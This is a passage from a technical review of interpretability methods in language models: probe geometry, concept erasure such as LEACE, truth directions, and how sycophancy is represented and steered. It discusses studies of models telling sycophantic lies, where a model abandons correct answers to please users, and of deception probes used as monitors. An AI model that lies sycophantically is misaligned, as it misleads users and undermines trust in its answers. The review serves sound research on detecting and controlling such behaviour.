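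Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people judge minds along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). In another part of the project, Metzgar had a version of the model without chat training compare 13 characters, including a frog, a robot and a baby, and reduced its answers to two factors. One factor correlated with people's ratings of experience (0.72, p = 0.006) and perhaps of agency (0.50, p = 0.086), and the other correlated with neither. The model's answers do not separate the two dimensions as people's do. The two factors are at right angles only because Metzgar rotated them with varimax, which keeps factors at right angles.

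### Right angles by construction

A researcher can impose right angles on fitted directions as well. To remove a belief direction $b$ from an empathy direction $e$, both of length 1, they subtract whatever part of $e$ lies along $b$:

$$e' = e-(b\cdot e)\,b$$

Subtracting from $e$ its component along the unit vector $b$ leaves a vector whose dot product with $b$ is $b\cdot e-(b\cdot e)(b\cdot b)=0$, because $b\cdot b=1$. The cosine is then zero for any two directions that were not exactly parallel, including warmth and empathy, or two estimates of the same concept that differ only by noise. The cosine before the subtraction is therefore the informative one, since a cosine of zero afterwards is no evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately.

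The result also depends on which direction the researcher removes from which. Take $b=(1,0)$ and $e=(0.8,0.6)$, which have a cosine of 0.8.

| Step | Belief direction | Empathy direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Remove belief from empathy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Remove empathy from belief | (0.6, -0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The last two rows show the directions rescaled to length 1. In both rows the cosine between belief and empathy is zero, but the two empathy directions have a cosine of only 0.6 with each other. This is because everything the concepts share counts as belief in the first order and as empathy in the second. With a longer list of concepts, the first keeps its whole direction, and the last keeps only the part that no combination of the others accounts for. Steering with the empathy direction could therefore have little effect if theory of mind is first and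 empathy last, and reversing the list could give the opposite result. Symmetric orthogonalisation adjusts all the directions together, so it doesn't require an order, but the cosines are still zero by construction.

The part of one direction that remains after removing another can also be mostly noise. With a cosine of 0.943, removing warmth from empathy leaves only 11% of the empathy direction's squared length. If the empathy estimate has a reliability of 0.9, which is normally very good, the remainder contains about 0.10 of signal and 0.10 of noise, so its reliability is about 0.5.

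Removing a shared component can still be useful, for instance to take out valence before comparing warmth with honesty. But the researcher has to test the remainder on held-out labelled texts to learn whether it still represents empathy.

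## Tests of transfer and erasure

The angles between probe directions are indirect evidence of whether a model represents Tom's belief separately from his distress. A researcher can also fit a probe on belief and test how well it classifies distress, or erase belief from the activations and test whether a new probe can still classify distress. Both tests have been studied most for truthfulness, where researchers ask whether one direction separates true from false on every subject, even when a model gives a wrong answer to please a user.

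### Reading a transfer matrix

With several datasets, the results form a transfer matrix with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) expects independent concepts to produce high scores on the diagonal and chance-level scores elsewhere. Scores fall below chance when two labels exclude each other, as when a probe for science texts is tested on the label for another subject. An AUROC of 0.1 therefore indicates a strong link, since reversing the probe's sign would give 0.9.

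A probe can transfer well between datasets because they share a format. In *Rift* (2026), lie probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were trained on geography, science or history, and each had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But all the lies came after the same role-play template and all the honest answers came after short, direct questions, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

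Low transfer is also ambiguous. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. Their AUROC on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they worked well on these statements in the middle layers.

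Two perpendicular components can produce this reversal. Let $g$ be a component that rises with truth in both kinds of statement, and $p$ one that rises with truth in plain statements and falls with it in negated ones. The difference between true and false is then $g+p$ for plain statements and $g-p$ for negated ones. A probe along $g+p$ separates the negated statements by

$$(g+p)\cdot(g-p)=\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

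which is negative whenever $p$ is longer. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the polarity component accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general component for about 0.1. At layer 12 both were at about 0.33, and after that the general one took over. A small shared component was thus already there at layer 7, when the transfer test gave its worst result.

Transfer also depends on the prompt. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model just read the statements, but their average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

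### Erasing a concept step by step

The older of the two main erasure methods is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove gender from word vectors. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept.
2. Remove from every vector the part that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

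The vectors no longer vary along the earlier directions, so each new direction is perpendicular to them. After 35 rounds, a linear gender classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the method hides a concept only from linear probes.

A single round of removal is often not enough, because a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the classes differ. In the earlier example with two correlated units, the difference in means is (1, 0) and Fisher's direction for belief is (1, -0.8). Projecting out Fisher's direction leaves about (0.39, 0.49) of the difference in means, and a new probe can still detect the belief with an AUROC of 0.63.

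In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear erasure succeeds exactly when every class has the same average activation. If the averages are equal, any linear probe has the same average score in each class, and no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. For a concept with two classes, removing one direction, the difference in means $\delta$, is therefore enough. Even when the averages are equal, a probe's AUROC can differ from 0.5 if the classes have differently shaped distributions (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

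LEACE removes it with the smallest possible average change to the activations. It first whitens them, which means rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two units are correlated. It then projects out the difference in means, and finally undoes the whitening. For two classes, the three steps combine into

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

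where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Fisher's direction $w$ determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction runs along the difference in means. In the two-unit example, leaving distress aside, this replaces the first unit with the value that the second unit predicts for it, $\mu_1+0.8(h_2-\mu_2)$. The belief is gone, but the variation the two units share remains. Ordinary ablation of $\delta$ would set the first unit to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two operations agree when the activations have a mean of zero, unit variances and no correlations.

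LEACE can be much more precise than iterative projection. It erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, by removing 17 dimensions, while iterative projection removed 360 in 20 rounds without fully erasing them. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how many separate representations of a concept a model has. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, likewise found that projecting out the difference in means a single time hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection.

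Removing anything from a model may damage it, so Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with the erasure of random subspaces of the same size. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

### What survives an erasure

If a new probe can still read belief after a researcher erases distress, that is only weak evidence that the two have separate directions, because some of the belief signal remains unless the two differences in means are parallel. If these differences have a cosine of 0.95 in whitened space, erasing distress leaves 31% of the distance between the means of the belief classes. If those means started 6 standard deviations apart, the remaining 1.9 still give an AUROC of 0.91. Researchers should therefore report how much the distance shrinks,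 and compare it with the effect of erasing an unrelated concept.

Correlated labels cause the opposite error. Suppose a false belief adds 1 to the first unit only and distress adds 1 to the second only, with independent noise of variance 1, but 80% of the characters with false beliefs are upset and only 20% of the others are. The difference between upset and calm stories is then (0.6, 1), since upset stories contain more false beliefs. Erasing this direction leaves only the score $h_1-0.6h_2$, which distinguishes false beliefs from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the first unit before erasure. Erasing distress has therefore made belief harder to detect, even though the model stores the two concepts in different units. The remaining score also still carries information about distress, because among characters with false beliefs it is lower for the upset ones.

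*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group defined by another label, and this case requires the second kind. Ravfogel and colleagues had already adapted their method by fitting each round's gender probe within a single profession. The crossed design removes the problem by making belief and distress uncorrelated.

### The case for orthogonal truths

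In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models have no common truth direction. They had three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, used a language model to judge the answers, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA test general knowledge, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic and word problems.

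In Qwen 2.5 7B, the main model, probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, and biology and mathematics were isolated from the other datasets. Most cosine similarities between probes were below 0.5, but the one between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. Transfer was better between probes with higher cosine similarity, but the correlation was only 0.59.

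Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the units they used, but those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. They also trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. With the default threshold, these probes classified 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones as correct, averaged over the held-out tasks. A nonlinear mixture of 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

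The held-out failures are the strongest evidence for separate directions, and the geometric evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the model's 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations above the average for random directions. Sparse probes can also use different units for the same information, because the sparsity penalty favours keeping only one of several interchangeable units.

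Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the simple sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the probes are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere destructively. This argument seems mistaken, because directions that overlap positively reinforce each other. Suppose each probe is $g+s_i$, where the shared part $g$ and the private parts $s_i$ are mutually perpendicular and of length 1. Any two probes then have a cosine of 0.5, and the sum of all seven is $7g+\sum_i s_i$. The shared part makes up 49/56, or seven eighths, of the sum's squared length.

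### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase, takes a middle position, that directions of different generality coexist. The team used five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also used three existing tests of deception and two new datasets of socially motivated lies.

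For sycophantic lying, Llama-3.3-70B first answered science and mathematics questions. It then answered them again with a prompt that included a biography of an expert user and the user's preferred answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original choice for the user's, and as honest if it kept a choice that the user shared. The model switched in 8.5% of cases. Sycophantic lying in this sense differs from sycophantic praise, and also from agreement, since the model agrees with the user in the honest cases too.

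In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The team counts true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of text. The results across kinds were:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One type of truth | Other types of truth | High |
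| One type of truth | Sycophantic or inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Inverted lying | Types of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as good as the best single-domain probe |

In the inverted dataset the honest statements are the false ones, so a probe that used only literal truth would rank the statements backwards and score near 0. The probe scored 0.28, so it used something besides literal truth and may have found something in common between the datasets.

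The disagreement with Azizian and colleagues may come partly from the labels. Their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which depends on how hard the question is and how confident the model is. The five types of truth mostly consist of claims written in advance and presented as the model's own statements. The way a model predicts its own errors could well vary more between tasks than the way it recognises that a triangle has three sides.

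### A shared concept or a combination

A joint probe that works on every domain shows that a single direction can separate true from false in all of them, but not that the model has a general concept of truth. A small example shows why, and why failed transfer doesn't rule out such a concept.

Suppose that in each domain truth raises a shared unit by 1 and a private unit, different for each domain, by 3. The noise in all units is independent with a variance of 1. The difference-in-means directions for two domains have a cosine of 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, and a probe fitted on one has an AUROC of only 0.59 on the other. Yet the shared unit alone would give 0.76 in every domain. Now compare a model without the shared unit, and fit each probe on a growing number of domains:

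| Domains in training | With shared unit: trained domains | With shared unit: new domain | Without: trained domains | Without: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

A joint probe trained on two domains does well on both whether or not they share anything. If the private differences were 10 instead of 3, a probe trained on ten domains with nothing in common would still have an AUROC of 0.99 on all of them. The two models give different results only on a new domain. Training on many domains helps the probe there, because the private parts average out while the shared part accumulates.

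The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success fits either account. The team favours a general direction, but also suggests that such directions may be superpositions of specific ones. Tests on held-out domains give mixed evidence. Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly after training on six tasks, although six may be too few. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Mahadik and Skapars' persona-based probes transferred better for both deception and sycophancy, so some failures come from how the probes are fitted rather than from the model.

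For someone building a monitor, the distinction may matter less than coverage of different types of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a universal deception probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound because the probes were chosen using the test results.

### General and specific directions by erasure

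*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used iterative projection in two stages to look for both kinds of direction. The first stage trained probes on all domains together, removing each direction before fitting the next, which gave five perpendicular directions. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The second stage fitted probes on one domain at a time, after removing these five directions and others shared by subsets of domains. The new probes were accurate on their own domain and near guessing on most others.

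This is good evidence that both general and dataset-specific directions can be found in the same activations. But the five general directions may not be five notions of truth, because iterative projection often needs many rounds to remove a single difference in means. The specific directions could also represent quirks of a dataset's wording, since a probe that relied on those quirks would be just as accurate within that dataset.

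In a second experiment, the team used LEACE to erase one type of truth and then refitted all the probes. The probe for the erased type fell to chance accuracy, by design, while the others stayed essentially perfect on their own data. As with distress and belief, the other probes' accuracy shows only that the differences in means are not parallel. The changes in transfer are more informative. After an erasure, a probe might still transfer well to some domains but fail completely on others, and which ones failed depended on the type erased. A single truth direction could not easily produce that pattern. The team then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the scores, which assigned most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. The model's penalty is smaller for one shared subspace than for several private ones, so the exact sizes are weaker evidence than the uneven failures.

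### Chat training and steering

The transfer from truth to sycophantic lying also depends on whether the model has had chat training. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The team suggests that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop in alignment appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so the result depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

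Finally, the team steered Llama-8B with general and specific directions on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05.

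We would expect the general direction to detect well and steer badly if it is a combination that the model itself doesn't use. But the questions test factual knowledge, which favours directions fitted on facts, and the direction specific to sycophantic lying did even worse than the general one. Testing steering on sycophantic lies as well would be fairer.

### What belief, emotion and empathy would need

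A truth probe can fail on sycophantic lies, even though researchers regard them as a case of truthfulness too. A belief probe's failure on distress is therefore evidence that belief and distress are separate concepts only if the probe succeeds on other kinds of belief. If a belief probe trained on hidden objects scores 0.6 on mistaken identities, a score of 0.55 on distress is very weak evidence of a separate concept.

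A test of transfer needs several domains for each concept. False beliefs could come from moved objects, mistaken identities, broken promises and outdated news, and distress from injury, loss, embarrassment and loneliness. Each domain should include true and false beliefs, each with and without distress, in the same mix of formats. The researcher would train the belief probe on all domains but one, then test it on both belief and distress in the remaining domain. High scores on belief and scores near 0.5 (chance) on distress, with the reverse for the distress probe, would support the claim that each probe is selective for its own concept. Scores well below 0.5 on the other concept would not support it, because they show that the probe's output is still related to that concept, with the opposite sign.

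Empathy is harder to include because it is a property of the reply, so all three probes would probably have to use the reply's tokens. Combining warm and matter-of-fact replies with the four combinations of belief and distress gives eight versions of each story. Erasure would then have to work within each combination, so that removing distress does not also remove the empathy that tends to accompany it.

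Testing on held-out domains can show that a direction generalizes beyond its training data, but not what it represents. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a truth probe fitted on plain text still had an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B when the statements appeared in a chat format, but it warns that such probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. A belief probe could likewise pass every held-out test by detecting surprise, since a story in which someone is mistaken usually contains an event that the character did not expect.

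## Sycophancy: angles and steering combined

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer, Duong, Zhan and Jiang, is the fullest study of sycophancy that both measures the angles between directions and steers with them. They conclude that models represent three behaviours separately: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. Their evidence that flattery is separate is good, but their evidence for two kinds of agreement is much weaker, because a model with a single agreement mechanism could produce most of the same results.

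### Three behaviours in nine datasets

Agreement is sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 - 12 = 5, and genuine when the claim is true, such as 18 - 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the user's claim is true. The prompts introduce the user as a mathematics professor to ensure that the praise is excessive.

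Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions to which the model knows the answer. When asked neutrally, the model had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be right. This filter excludes cases where the model agrees out of ignorance, but it also means that "genuine agreement" may involve no deference, since the model would have given the same answer anyway.

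The nine datasets contain about 40,000 pairs of prompts and replies. One covers arithmetic, and the others cover cities and their countries, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers, and general claims. The team varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. The replies come from templates because the unsteered model almost never agrees with a false claim on these questions.

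For each behaviour and dataset, the team took the average activation at the last token of the reply and subtracted the average over all other examples. They scaled the nine resulting vectors to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and took its first singular vector, the direction that best fits all nine. The token position matters here too. In Llama-3.3-70B, the directions from arithmetic and from general claims had a cosine of 0.68 at the last token but -0.12 two tokens earlier.

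In Qwen3-30B, the main model, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. The same pattern appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The team then steered three of the models. For each direction, they measured the change in its target behaviour and the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours, both in percentage points and averaged over layers. They called a layer selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as either of the others. They counted any side effect below 1 point as 1 point so that tiny side effects wouldn't produce huge ratios.

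| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
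| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

For the two kinds of agreement, the angle and steering results could both have a simpler explanation, so the match between them may be weaker evidence for three separate behaviours than it looks.

### One agreement feature is enough

Suppose the model has one feature for agreeing with the user, with direction $a$, and one for whether the user's claim is true, with direction $t$. Let the two be perpendicular. If the four combinations are equally common, and we measure activations from their overall average, the group averages are:

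| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | $(a+t)/2$ | $(a-t)/2$ |
| Model disagrees | $(-a+t)/2$ | $(-a-t)/2$ |

The four averages add up to zero. The average of any three is therefore minus one third of the remaining one, and contrasting one group with the other three gives 4/3 of that group's own average. The two agreement directions are

$$d_{\text{syc}}=\tfrac23(a-t),\qquad d_{\text{gen}}=\tfrac23(a+t)$$

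and their cosine is

$$\cos(d_{\text{syc}},d_{\text{gen}})=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

The cosine is close to 1 when $t$ is much shorter than $a$ and falls to 0 as $t$ grows to the length of $a$, even though the model still has only one agreement feature. A cosine of 0.99 requires $t$ to be 7% as long as $a$, and a cosine of 0.07 requires 93%. The angles in Qwen3-30B could mean that the model computes whether the claim is true between layers 10 and 25. The later realignment would only require $t$ to shrink relative to $a$.

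The derivation depends on what each behaviour is contrasted with. Vennemeyer and colleagues say they used all examples without the behaviour as the negative class, so the negative class for sycophantic agreement includes genuine agreement. Their confusion matrices for Llama-3.3-70B contain 10,000 cases of each kind of agreement and 20,000 of disagreement, which is consistent with four equal groups. If they had compared agreement with disagreement separately for false claims and true claims, $t$ would have cancelled and both directions would be $a$, with a cosine of 1.

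The same account fits the classification results. If $t$ is negligible, the sycophantic direction can rank sycophantic agreement above the disagreement examples, which are two thirds of the negative class, but can separate it from genuine agreement, the remaining third, only at chance. Its AUROC is then at most 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83. The team reports roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in early layers. Once $t$ is as long as $a$, sycophantic agreement has the highest average score of the four groups, and the AUROC can approach 1, as it does in the middle layers.

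In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about another study, which looked for sycophancy components by contrasting correct with incorrect user opinions. They suspect that it found components for truthfulness instead.

### Removing the other directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's subspace, built from its nine directions, and tested whether the other directions could still classify. In later layers, each behaviour became undetectable only when they removed its own subspace. In early layers, removing the subspace for genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, and vice versa.

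The single-feature account predicts this too. When $t$ is much shorter than $a$, $a+t$ and $a-t$ are almost the same direction, so removing one removes most of the other. They are perpendicular when $t$ is as long as $a$, and removing one then leaves the other intact. The drop to chance after removing a behaviour's own subspace is also uninformative, because the team did not fit a new probe. If the old probe's direction lies in the removed subspace, its score is zero for every text.

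In a further test, they removed the subspaces of the two other behaviours before steering, and the steering remained selective. But if we remove $a+t$ from $a-t$, what remains is proportional to

$$\lVert t\rVert^2a-\lVert a\rVert^2t$$

This still contains $a$, so steering along it can still increase agreement in general.

### No room to move

The steering results don't settle whether genuine and sycophantic agreement are separate features, because the knowledge filter left little room for a shared effect to appear. Steering a single agreement feature should affect agreement with true and false claims alike, but before steering, the model already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Half the claims were true, so genuine agreement was at its maximum of about 50% of replies, and sycophantic agreement was near 0%.

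The team therefore steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Each intervention would appear perfectly selective, as in the table, even if both only changed a single tendency to agree. Increasing that tendency would make the model accept more false claims, but its agreement with true claims could not rise. Decreasing it would make the model reject more true claims, but its agreement with false claims could not fall.

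Steering towards sycophantic agreement mostly did not lower genuine agreement. Side effects this small exclude some possibilities, such as the steering making the model answer at random.

The limits matter less for praise. If praise and agreement shared a component for pleasing the user, steering towards praise should have raised sycophantic agreement, which had plenty of room to rise. In the two Qwen models, agreement hardly rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest side effect averaged 7.9 points, so praise may not be fully separate there. The low cosines are also more informative for praise. The team varied praise independently of agreement and truth, so a shared component would have shown up in the angle instead of cancelling.

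### Steering on harder questions

The team's test on TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions, best addresses the problem of ceilings and floors. For example, a user asks what is underneath Denver airport and suggests a secret military base. The team did not apply the knowledge filter here, and Qwen3-30B often agreed with false claims before any steering. The table gives each kind of agreement as a percentage of all 2,451 answers.

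| Direction | Strength | Agrees with false claim | Agrees with true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement | -32 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| | +32 | 52.7 | 6.3 |
| Genuine agreement | -32 | 49.6 | 5.3 |
| | +32 | 50.7 | 9.1 |
| Praise | -32 or +32 | 50.0 | 6.2 |

The genuine-agreement direction raised agreement with true claims more than the sycophantic direction did, but it raised agreement with false claims less, by 0.9 points compared with 2.9. This is evidence that the two directions don't control a single tendency to agree, because then the direction with the larger effect on true claims should also have had the larger effect on false ones. However, the effects are small given that the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment, and they come from one layer of one model. The paper also doesn't report how many of the claims were true, so we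 can't tell how far genuine agreement could have risen.

Even this result could come from two general features, without separate mechanisms for genuine and sycophantic agreement. Suppose the model has one feature for agreement, $a$, and another for whether its own reply is accurate, $c$. Genuine agreement is accurate and sycophantic agreement is not, so the same contrasts give $a+c$ and $a-c$. Steering along $a-c$ pushes the model to agree and to be inaccurate. Accepting a false claim does both, but accepting a true claim would be accurate, so the two pushes conflict. Steering along $a+c$ pushes the model to agree and to be accurate, which it can do together only when the claim is true. Each direction could therefore selectively control one kind of agreement.

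The TruthfulQA result is clearer for praise. The reported selectivity of 14.3 implies that steering changed praise by about 14 points, while agreement with false claims changed by only 0.2 points, even though it could have risen or fallen.

The team's other outside benchmark, SYCON-Bench, consists of conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering along the sycophantic direction made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. The benchmark does not test whether steering towards sycophancy also changed the model's agreement with users who are right.

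*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares sycophancy with truthfulness directly by steering Gemma-3 along directions in its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Steering for truthfulness made both first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from abandoning right answers when a user objected. Steering against sycophancy greatly reduced these reversals with little effect on accuracy. Giving way to a user therefore involves more than a lack of truthfulness, but the comparison does not show whether the model uses the same mechanism when it agrees with a user who is correct.

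### Agreement with true statements

A developer who steers against sycophancy also needs to know whether the model will stop agreeing with users who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by stating each side of 25 topics in a separate conversation and asking the model to reply as a friend. Buchan counted seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, as sycophantic because the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. On six scientific and historical facts, the model accepted the true side and almost always rejected the false one.

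The steering direction was the average layer 8 activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with the true statements by 20%. Without one fact that the model had accepted only about half the time, the starting rate for true statements was 96% and the reduction was 14%.

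We would expect the model to agree less with true statements, because the direction contrasts only agreement with disagreement. It is roughly $-a$ in the notation above. The result shows that a common way of building a "sycophancy direction" can produce a direction for agreement in general. It doesn't show that a direction built from true and false claims would have the same fault.

Buchan argues that the much larger effect on sycophantic topics cannot come from a uniform reduction in agreement, because the starting rates were similar. But similar rates near 100% can correspond to very different log-odds. If steering lowered the log-odds of agreement by 4.9, a rate of 93% would fall to 9%, but a rate of 99.9% would fall only to 88%. With 20 answers per statement, a true rate of 99.9% would usually be measured as 100%. A single direction for general agreement could therefore produce most of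 the difference if the model's starting log-odds were higher for facts than for matters of taste. Measuring log-odds directly would test this.

The study also found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy different subspaces. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. However, the sycophantic examples were mostly about topics such as pets and drinks, and the factual ones about topics such as vaccines and evolution, so the subspaces may differ because the topics do. The random splits could not control for this because they mixed the topics. Splitting by topic would be a better control.

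The drop in agreement with true statements depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with three of these statements fell from 100% to 97% in the friendly conversation but from 100% to 70% with a neutral prompt, so a developer who tested only the friendly conversation would have missed most of the drop.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) seems to find the opposite, but its test is too small to rule out a loss like the one Buchan found. It reports that a Qwen model still gave the correct fact on all 16 test claims when steered with a standard sycophancy vector, a sceptic vector or a judge vector. Only eight of those claims were true. If steering gave the model a 14% chance of rejecting each true claim, it would still accept all eight about 30% of the time.

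Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may not be the same thing in every model, which is another reason to be careful about comparing these studies. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.84 between the factual and opinion steering vectors in Gemma-3-12B, where each vector also worked well on the other behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

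### Before the reply and after it

Vennemeyer and colleagues derived their directions from complete replies, many of which the model would never have written. So a direction that identifies sycophantic text may not predict when a model is about to be sycophantic.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for that earlier signal in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, a user objected, and the models often switched to a wrong answer. The researchers took the difference in means, just before the second reply, between cases where the model switched and cases where it held firm. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the 52 training examples but 0.53 on questions left out of the fit. With 355 examples, the best layer reached 0.58, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.55, within the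 range for shuffled labels. The same method detected whether the user had objected at all with an AUROC of 1.00, so the procedure worked.

Results may differ for larger models or other ways of reading the activations. But the contrast in AUROC shows that a direction's success on scripted replies is little evidence that it can predict sycophancy in advance.

### Sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits

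Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that a sycophancy direction is a combination of directions for personality traits, such as agreeableness minus conscientiousness. They fitted a direction for each of six traits in four small models. The sycophancy direction aligned most with extraversion and noticeably with honesty-humility, although people who score low on honesty-humility tend to flatter. These alignments are only cosine similarities, and the paper leaves for future work a test of whether adding the trait directions together produces sycophancy. Without that test, the alignment could come from a shared style in the training texts, such as enthusiasm.

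The same team followed this up in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), using Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A probe separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward, which is unsurprising because each persona had its own system prompt. Without personas, a probe still reached 96.7%, but the situations that prompted each kind of agreement also differed.

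Their other results suggest a shared mechanism. The three kinds shared a dominant direction and relied on largely the same attention heads. Removing the directions found for any one kind had less than 7% of the effect on the model's output that removing the whole layer's activation had. The team did not try to steer the model from one kind to another.

### An experiment that would decide

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that steering can change sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement, whereas Buchan finds that it reduces both. They built their directions from different contrasts, so their data conflict less than their conclusions do. Both sets of results are compatible with one agreement feature combined with information about truth or accuracy.

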